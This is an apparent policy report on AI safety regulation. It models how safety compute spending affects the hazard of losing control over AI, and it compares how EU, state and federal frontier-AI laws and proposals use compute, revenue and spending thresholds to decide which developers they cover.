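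Knowledge can also go out of date. If half of what researchers know stops applying each year, a developer that adds one unit of knowledge a year never has more than two. Flat spending would then maintain a fixed stock of knowledge while the models keep getting stronger.

### Gan's model

The economist Gan's model of safety compute makes it possible to put rough numbers on the difference between a share and an amount. It follows one developer for 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a permanent loss of control over AI. In Gan's baseline,

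monthly growth of S = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

hazard = danger × e^(−S)

where s is the share of the developer's compute that goes to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, splits the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

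With a 5 percent share, the bracket equals one and S grows by 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another companion paper, calculates that a year of research at this rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the developer has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so a developer has to quadruple the share to double that half.

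Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so a flat amount for safety halves as a share of the total every six months. Safety's share never falls below 5 percent in Gan's tests, but his equations can be used to compare a constant 5 percent share with a flat amount that starts at 5 percent.

| | Constant 5 percent share | Flat amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety compute after 18 months, relative to the start | 8 times | Same |
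| Share of compute after 18 months | 5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Speed of learning after 18 months, relative to the start | 100 percent | 68 percent |
| Knowledge gained, S | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Hazard after 18 months, as a portion of what it would be with no knowledge | 21 percent | 28 percent |

With the flat amount, safety's share falls by seven eighths, but learning slows by only a third. If the spare compute goes to customers, so that new capabilities arrive no sooner, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months rises from 75 percent to at most 84 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. The result depends on those guesses and isn't an estimate of the real danger.

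The flat amount does as well as it does mainly because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. If all learning needed it, the final hazard would be 80 percent higher with the flat amount than with the constant share, instead of about 34 percent higher. The assumption that learning depends on the share of compute, rather than the quantity, puts the flat amount at a disadvantage. Gan mentions a variant in which the compute-dependent half of learning grows with the square root of the quantity. In that variant, a flat amount would keep producing knowledge at its original speed, while a constant share would be producing it almost twice as fast by the end.

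The $25 million minimum is far smaller than the amount in the table. Spent entirely on compute, it would be about 0.2 percent of the large developer's $12 billion compute bill. The formula gives a learning speed of 60 percent of the baseline, compared with 50 percent for no dedicated compute. After 18 months of budget growth, the 60 percent falls to 54 percent. Even 60 percent may be too high, because the formula's square root makes the first few dollars by far the most productive, when in reality a tiny budget might be too small to run a useful experiment.

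Gan's results also partly support a falling share. He finds that a regulator who takes extra safety compute from customers should take more of it early, because early knowledge reduces all later hazard. Under his baseline assumptions, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10.5 percent a month when the regulator can adjust both. A flat amount's share falls at a similar rate, 10.9 percent a month. But his regulator starts from a much higher share. If the share is held constant, his limit on customers' losses allows safety almost 15 percent of all compute. The case for early spending could also reverse if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5 percent a month, for instance because stronger models were much better at doing it.

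In this model, the low starting level of a $25 million minimum is a bigger problem than its decline. The decline matters more if new models make old safety knowledge obsolete, which Gan's baseline rules out.

### Raising the minimum over time

The obvious fix is to raise the minimum as budgets grow. Tying it to consumer prices would barely help, because budgets are tripling. A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as a minimum that doubles every year. Developers would know in advance what they owed, but the schedule would be wrong as soon as growth sped up or slowed down. Alternatively, a regulator could revise the amount periodically. If budgets triple annually and the regulator revises the minimum every two years, its share of a developer's budget falls to one ninth of its starting level before each revision.

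The minimum would adjust faster if the law indexed it to the combined spending of the few largest developers, or to the computing power of the AI chips sold each year. The auditor would still not need to measure every covered developer's budget, so the fixed minimum would keep much of its simplicity. But a spending index would bring back some of the problems of a percentage floor, because the largest developers could lower their obligation by reporting less. The total computing power sold is harder for one developer to manipulate, but it can grow more slowly than frontier budgets, as it has recently.

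Indexing also makes the minimum harder on developers that grow slowly. If the minimum multiplies by k each year, the relative burden after t years becomes

relative burden = (F / B) × (k / g)ᵗ

An indexed minimum stays a constant share of a developer's budget only if that budget grows as fast as the index. If the minimum starts at $25 million and doubles every year, a small developer whose budget stays at $50 million would have to spend its entire budget on safety after one year and twice its budget after two. A minimum that rises with the largest companies' budgets can therefore work only if the law exempts developers whose budgets grow more slowly.

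## Which developers current laws and bills cover

A law that exempts slower-growing developers needs a rule for identifying them. No legislature has written such a rule for a spending minimum, but several have for fixed tasks such as writing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. A legislator who wanted a fixed minimum would probably reuse one of those rules.

### How a coverage test works

Whether a law covers a developer usually depends first on training compute. California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the FLOP used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds California's threshold. The law covers a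 developer once it starts training a model of that size, even if it never finishes. A start-up that makes small changes to another company's frontier model seems to fall outside the law, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

The next test is often the company's size. California counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a corporation can't lower its total by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A company that meets only the compute test is a "frontier developer" with light duties, and one that also had more than $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer" with the full set.

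A law's coverage can depend as much on whether it joins its tests with "and" or "or" as on the thresholds it sets. Adding a test exempts more developers if they must meet every test to be covered, and covers more if meeting one is enough. Anthropic (2026) uses both in its June proposal for federal rules, which would cover developers that meet a compute test and either a revenue test or a spending test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would place developers in its upper tiers only if they meet all three.

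| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the regulator | No test | Since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | For full duties, revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | From January 2027 |
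| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's definition | Close to California's definition | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | One year after the government licenses an available assessor |
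| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Not in force |

The final RAISE Act definitions, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeat California's almost word for word. Illinois appears to use much the same definitions, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats those of the three states as a common set.

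The EU's test is the broadest. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a company has to comply if it used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model it deploys in Europe, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European regulators can also designate smaller models that they consider risky. The EU has no revenue test, although it makes some allowances for small firms. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17.5 million, a tenth of the cost of reaching the American threshold.

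### What a covered developer has to do

Most of the duties are fixed tasks. In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also lists a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

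A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. Its reports on new models must summarise its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any risks it has found in its internal use of its models.

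The smaller companies' duties may be even lighter in practice. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but wouldn't face a fine under that clause.

New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires a more detailed framework. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, it also bars all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Only large developers are barred from making false statements about their compliance with a framework, since only they need one.

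Illinois will require annual outside audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CSIS reports that these audits are optional in California and New York. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the audit is probably the most expensive requirement in any of the three states, and its price will depend more on how many models and records the auditor has to examine than on the company's revenue.

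Anthropic's proposal sets fixed tasks on a faster schedule. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and a "system card" (a description of a model's abilities and risks) with each significantly more capable release. It would certify once a year that it follows its framework and report incidents within 15 days. It would need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The proposal also calls for a security programme, whose cost would vary because the programme is scaled to the damage a theft could cause.

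An audit's price also depends on who may perform it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated later in the year would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Such competition would reduce the burden on smaller developers but make the audits less valuable.

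The cost of the EU's duties is harder to estimate because many of them have no fixed size. Its Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also expects independent evaluators to test each new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Evaluators should have "adequate" computing power, staff and time, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access. Larger models need more resources to be tested adequately, so the largest developers will probably pay more.

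### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, sorts developers more finely than any state law does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced.

| Tier | Money tests, over 36 months | Duties added at this tier | Outside reviewer |
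| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual audit; quarterly summary of risks from internal use; registration and fee | An independent auditor, who needs no licence |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months | A licensed independent verification organisation |

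The duties accumulate, so a very large developer needs both an auditor and a verification organisation, and will receive at least three outside reports a year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. It must have relevant technical experience and no financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. It sends its report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time. The company then has 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the organisation has seven more days to give its opinion of the answer.

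The bill defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer with more dangerous models would have to do more to meet this standard, much as it would under an outcome requirement. But the fines in that part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, are for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or file the right reports, so a developer would not automatically be fined for inadequate precautions. The Commerce Secretary could restrict the developer's models if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the department's later regulations might require some corrections.

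The company-size tests differ from California's in what they measure and when. The government would check them on the first day of every month, looking back three years, and a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish its framework, register and hire an auditor. In California, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February becomes a large developer the following January. But a three-year total rises slowly even when annual spending is growing fast. A company that triples its spending every year reaches $1 billion over three years only when it is spending about $690 million a year.

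Spending includes everything a developer pays for AI development, training, security and evaluation, however its accountants book the cost, so a developer can't choose whether to count a chip purchase at once or over several years. Safety work also counts towards the threshold for a "large" developer, so one that spent $25 million a year to meet a fixed minimum would be $75 million closer to it after three years. The bill counts affiliates' spending too, but its definition of affiliates mentions only companies that control one another through an intermediary. Read literally, that excludes a directly owned subsidiary, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

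The FRONTIER Act ties coverage to development spending, which Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the thresholds are low enough to cover some companies far behind the leaders. If Z.ai kept spending at its 2025 rate of roughly $510 million a year, it would pass the $1 billion threshold in two years, while MiniMax, at $250 million a year, would stay below it. To be covered, either company would also have to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 alone almost reaches the three-year threshold for the top tier.

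### Where the three example developers fall

To classify the three developers, suppose the large one earns $20 billion a year and trained its biggest model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The medium one earns $400 million and used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The small one earns $10 million and used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a training run that costs about $26 million. All three earn their revenue entirely from AI, operate in Europe and the United States, and have had steady revenues and budgets for three years.

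| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Full duties | Light duties | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Large tier | Exempt |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Exempt, just | Exempt |

The medium developer's coverage varies the most. Over three years, it has $1.2 billion of revenue and $3 billion of spending, so it falls well inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier. (If it had tripled its budget each year to reach $1 billion, its total spending would be $1.4 billion and it would still be in that tier.) In the states, its annual revenue is $100 million too low for the full duties. The test in Anthropic's proposal is spending of more than $1 billion a year. The medium developer spends exactly $1 billion, so one more dollar would bring it in.

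The FRONTIER Act would therefore increase the medium developer's obligations, even though it would also replace state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill's preemption clause targets. Some other companies would have fewer obligations. For example, a company that earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years has full duties in California but would be in the bottom federal tier.

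These thresholds also determine how much of a developer's spending a fixed minimum could take up. If the EU applied the $25 million minimum at its compute threshold, even the small developer would have to meet it. If the minimum applied to the FRONTIER Act's large tier, the smallest covered company would have to spend 7.5 percent of its development budget on safety, because $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year. The smallest company in the top tier would have to spend 0.75 percent.

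A company can be much weaker financially than its spending suggests, though. The large tier's revenue threshold is equivalent to less than $17 million a year, so the minimum safety spending could be one and a half times a covered company's annual sales. Investors would have to fund it, as they already fund nearly all of such a company's other spending.

### A company with no revenue

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, strongly supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks its top tier has a loophole. A developer counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and stay out of the tier.

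The loophole is larger than his example suggests. A company that spends $12 billion over three years and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but earns nothing, also falls outside the large tier, which requires more than $50 million in revenue. It therefore needs no framework, auditor or registration. It must publish a report only once it makes a model available to outsiders, so if it keeps its models to itself, its only routine duty is to report critical safety incidents. The bill's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would be especially informative for a company like this, but only large developers have to submit them.

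The revenue tests make a difference only for developers that spend heavily and sell comparatively little. Start-ups with small budgets don't need them, because the spending tests already exclude those companies. Having few customers limits misuse, but it doesn't protect against theft or loss of control.

King proposes changing "and" to "or", so that a frontier developer that passed either test would count as very large. The $12 billion company would then have the duties of all three tiers. But his proposal changes only the top tier, so a company that spent $8 billion and earned nothing would still be in the bottom tier.

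Changing the test to "or" would also cover companies that few people have in mind, because the bill counts gross revenue from any business. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that spent $200 million training one frontier model would become a very large developer, and a licensed organisation would assess it at least twice a year. The same change in the large tier would cover any frontier developer with average sales of $17 million a year, regardless of how much it spent.

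Anthropic's wording avoids both results. Meeting its spending test is enough for coverage, so it would cover the $12 billion company if it spent $4 billion a year. Its revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so it would exempt the supermarket chain unless the chain's AI sales passed $500 million. Dropping the FRONTIER Act's revenue tests and keeping its spending tests would have a similar effect, except that a developer with high AI sales and modest spending would be placed in a lower tier.

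### How California got its revenue test

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, had no revenue test. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally used the same two thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $175 million, so the cost threshold would exempt no model above the compute threshold. If chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the cost threshold would start to exempt some of these models after about two years.

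SB 53 originally used compute alone to determine which developers it covered. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an amendment that added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Experts advising the governor had recommended using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. Anthropic, which later supported the bill, had included the $100 million figure in a transparency proposal earlier that month.

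By 2 September the figure was $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of that day's version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the change was one of several meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments.

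The September version also created the lighter tier for developers that pass only the compute test. Under the July version, the medium developer, with $400 million in revenue, would have had every duty, including the annual audit. Under the final law, it must publish a short report with each model and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and a frontier model would have had no duties under the July version but has light ones under the final law.

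In 2026, New York amended its RAISE Act to replace its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. California chose its revenue threshold partly to calm opponents of its bill, and that threshold now also helps determine which developers have full duties in New York.

California's legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change the definition by regulation. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department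 raise its thresholds but never lower them, while King wants the compute threshold to be adjustable in both directions.

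## How well training compute picks out the right developers

The EU, the three American states and both federal proposals all start with training compute. Legislators use it to estimate how dangerous a model might be and how much its developer can afford, neither of which they can easily see. For a $25 million spending minimum, what the developer can afford matters as much as how dangerous the model is.

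### Why legislators start with compute

Compute has one large practical advantage in that developers know the figure early. They choose the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so they can work out beforehand whether the law will apply. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and revenue comes even later.

Compute also roughly predicts what a model can do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests. Since large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold excludes nearly all developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above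 10²⁶.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told the experts advising California on frontier models that compute is an excellent initial filter. It suggested judging any legal definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily it can be changed. Compute is a clear measure, but it tracks risk less well and can be a poor guide to what a developer can afford.

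### What it costs to reach the threshold

The cost of a training run of C FLOP depends on how many useful operations a chip performs each second, u, and what the chip costs to rent for an hour, p:

cost of the run = p × C / (3,600 × u)

An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. The table repeats the calculation at higher prices and for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that is about 2.25 times as fast in the same 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's $5 price is an assumption.

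| Chip | Price per hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| H100 | $2.50 | $17.5 million | $175 million |
| H100 | $3.25 | $23 million | $230 million |
| B200 | $5.00 | $15 million | $150 million |
| B200, 8-bit arithmetic | $5.00 | $8 million | $80 million |

The newer chip saves money only if it rents for less than 2.25 times the price of the old one. Using 8-bit numbers could save more, because the chip can process them twice as fast and the legal thresholds count operations regardless of precision. But the last row is optimistic, because DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and got only about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip, though its chips were as fast as an H100. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $16 million, close to the figure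 in the first row.

In every row, a $25 million duty costs more than the run of 10²⁵ FLOP that triggers it. The run would cost as much as the duty only if an H100 rented for about $3.60 an hour.

Comparing the minimum with the cost of a single run exaggerates the burden somewhat, because developers also pay for staff, experiments and failed runs. Suppose the largest run takes half of the development budget, roughly as it does for the small developer. The minimum then takes 71 percent of a $35 million budget for a company at 10²⁵ FLOP, and 7 percent of a $350 million budget for one at 10²⁶ FLOP. A legislator would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to bring the burden there down to the medium developer's 2.5 percent.

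### Cheaper compute brings in smaller developers

A threshold that suits today's prices will not suit them for long. If chips keep getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year, starting from $2.50 per GPU-hour, the sums change like this:

| | Now | In three years | In six years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run | $17.5 million | $8 million | $3.6 million |
| Cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | $175 million | $80 million | $36 million |
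| Minimum as a share of the 10²⁵ run | 143 percent | 314 percent | 690 percent |
| Minimum as a share of the 10²⁶ run | 14 percent | 31 percent | 69 percent |

The small developer spends $26 million on its largest run, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it kept spending the same amount, its largest run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over seven years. If it doubled that spending every year, it would reach that level in two years.

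A fixed minimum combined with a fixed compute threshold therefore works less well over time. As budgets grow, the $25 million becomes trivial for the largest developers, and as chips get cheaper, smaller and smaller developers cross the threshold and have to spend it.

### How many models will be above the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a fixed threshold would cover by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, estimated from a detailed analysis of chip supply and use, and 6.3, estimated from past growth in training compute. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They also assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

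Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern they found in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much total compute. In 2023, for example, 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The forecast also depends on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest run, since a smaller share leaves room for more companies at the frontier. That share has varied a lot, with GPT-3 taking 46 percent of the total in 2020 and Google's Minerva 15 percent in 2022.

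| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public models in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90 percent range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025, a threshold of 10²⁵ covered about 15 times as many models as a threshold of 10²⁶. In the median forecast for 2028, it covers only twice as many. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would therefore exempt most of the covered models in 2025 but only half of them in 2028.

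Epoch AI made another forecast from different inputs, including investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly 110 for the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if investment in the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion, to 528, if it reaches $1 trillion.

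The agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 models it recorded for 2023. The number of models above each threshold is also probably rising more slowly than in the median forecasts, if EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* is about right to put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 20 times Gemini Ultra's total, or growth of about 2.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI's median scenario assumed 4.6-fold.

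A count of models also overstates the number of developers. If each company that trains models above 10²⁵ FLOP had released five of them by the end of 2028, the median forecast of 165 models would mean 33 companies. No single law would cover all of them. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate models released only in other countries, such as China.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

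A law could define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far instead of fixing a number. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ once somebody trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷.

The number of models covered then stays nearly flat, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. Epoch AI projects a median of 11 models for the same group in 2030, but its scenarios range more widely, from 3 to 56, because the past trend is weak.

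The moving line suits a spending minimum because cheaper chips no longer push small developers over it. Suppose the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year while chips become 30 percent more cost-effective. The cost of a run that reaches the line then rises about 3.5-fold a year, from $175 million to $620 million after the first year, and the $25 million minimum falls from 14 percent of that cost to 4 percent.

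The drawback is that a developer's duties now depend on what its competitors do, often in secret. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can't tell whether the law will cover it unless it knows the size of the largest run. A regulator could solve that by collecting the sizes of developers' runs and announcing a threshold once a year.

A harder problem is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its size relative to other models. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a rival trains one twenty times larger. Under a relative threshold, though, the rival's training run would release the first developer from its duties. That might be acceptable for dangers that appear first in the largest models and that society then learns to manage, but it makes little sense for dangers that persist.

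### Strong models below the threshold

A compute threshold can also miss models that should be covered, because adding training compute is only one of several ways to make a model more capable.

One alternative is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a rival company buys 100 billion tokens of its output. At two FLOP per parameter per token, generating them takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The rival then trains its own model of 50 billion parameters, first on 10 trillion ordinary tokens and then on the ones it bought, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model has some of the abilities of one trained with about 30 times as much compute, but it is well below even the EU's threshold. Including the compute used to generate the purchased tokens barely changes the total. In its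 June 2026 framework, Anthropic wants developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and report it to the government and to each other.

Fine-tuning a published model costs even less. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of biology text takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,000 of chip time. California doesn't count the original developer's compute, so a company that did this would be far below the threshold. European rules may cover some companies that modify a covered model. Kumar and Manning say their forecast would then be too low, since it leaves such companies out.

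Training compute also leaves out the computing done when a model is used. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Letting it work on a hard problem for a million tokens takes 1,000 times as much computing and often produces a better answer. Even if the chips run at a tenth of their training efficiency, the longer attempt costs about $3.50. The model's training compute, and therefore its legal status, stays the same.

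Over several years, better algorithms probably matter most. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, below the EU's line. If chips also became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, its training cost would fall from $175 million to $10 million in three years, and the small developer could easily afford it.

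When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses 10²⁵ FLOP instead. In it, Anthropic says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall further and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

As chips get cheaper, a legislator has to raise a fixed training compute threshold to keep sparing small developers. But algorithms also improve, so the legislator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability. Changing the threshold to fix one of these problems makes the other worse.

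A capability test could separate the two questions. LawAI considers such tests a particularly promising complement to compute thresholds. Developers above the compute threshold would have to test their models, and the results would determine which of them owe the full set of duties. But a developer would learn its full obligations only after paying for the training run, losing the early certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive.

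### David Sacks's objection to 10²⁵

David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, thinks Anthropic's lower threshold covers far too much. On 17 October 2026, the day after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Sacks asked on X whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

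Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they complained it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Sacks's arithmetic is sound if leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, such a run costs $1.75 billion, compared with $17.5 million for a run at the proposed threshold. He would also be right about who bears the burden if the law used compute alone, as the EU's does.

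Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company must pass either the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion spending test, in addition to the compute test. EconoTimes' report of the November remarks mentions neither the revenue test nor the spending test. The leaked draft presumably includes both, since Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translates the company's framework into legislative language. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the draft keeps both tests, it exempts an independent developer that trains a $17.5 million model, and it exempts a start-up with a $350 million budget unless the start-up's AI revenue passes $500 million.

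With those tests in place, lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ adds only companies that pass a money test and whose largest model used an amount of compute between the two thresholds. Some would be software companies that earn most of their AI revenue from products built on other firms' models. Others would be well-funded developers that get strong results from relatively little compute and that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss.

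Sacks said "eventually", and his objection is stronger over a longer period. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million revenue threshold only for inflation. A start-up with $20 million of AI revenue would pass it within three years if that revenue tripled every year. By then a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP might cost $8 million, so the compute test would exclude hardly any company with that much revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars.

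Those are large start-ups, however, and a company with $500 million in AI revenue is not really an independent developer. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would also review the criteria at least once a year, but that may not prevent the problem if the agency can only recommend changes rather than make them.

### Compute, revenue or company spending

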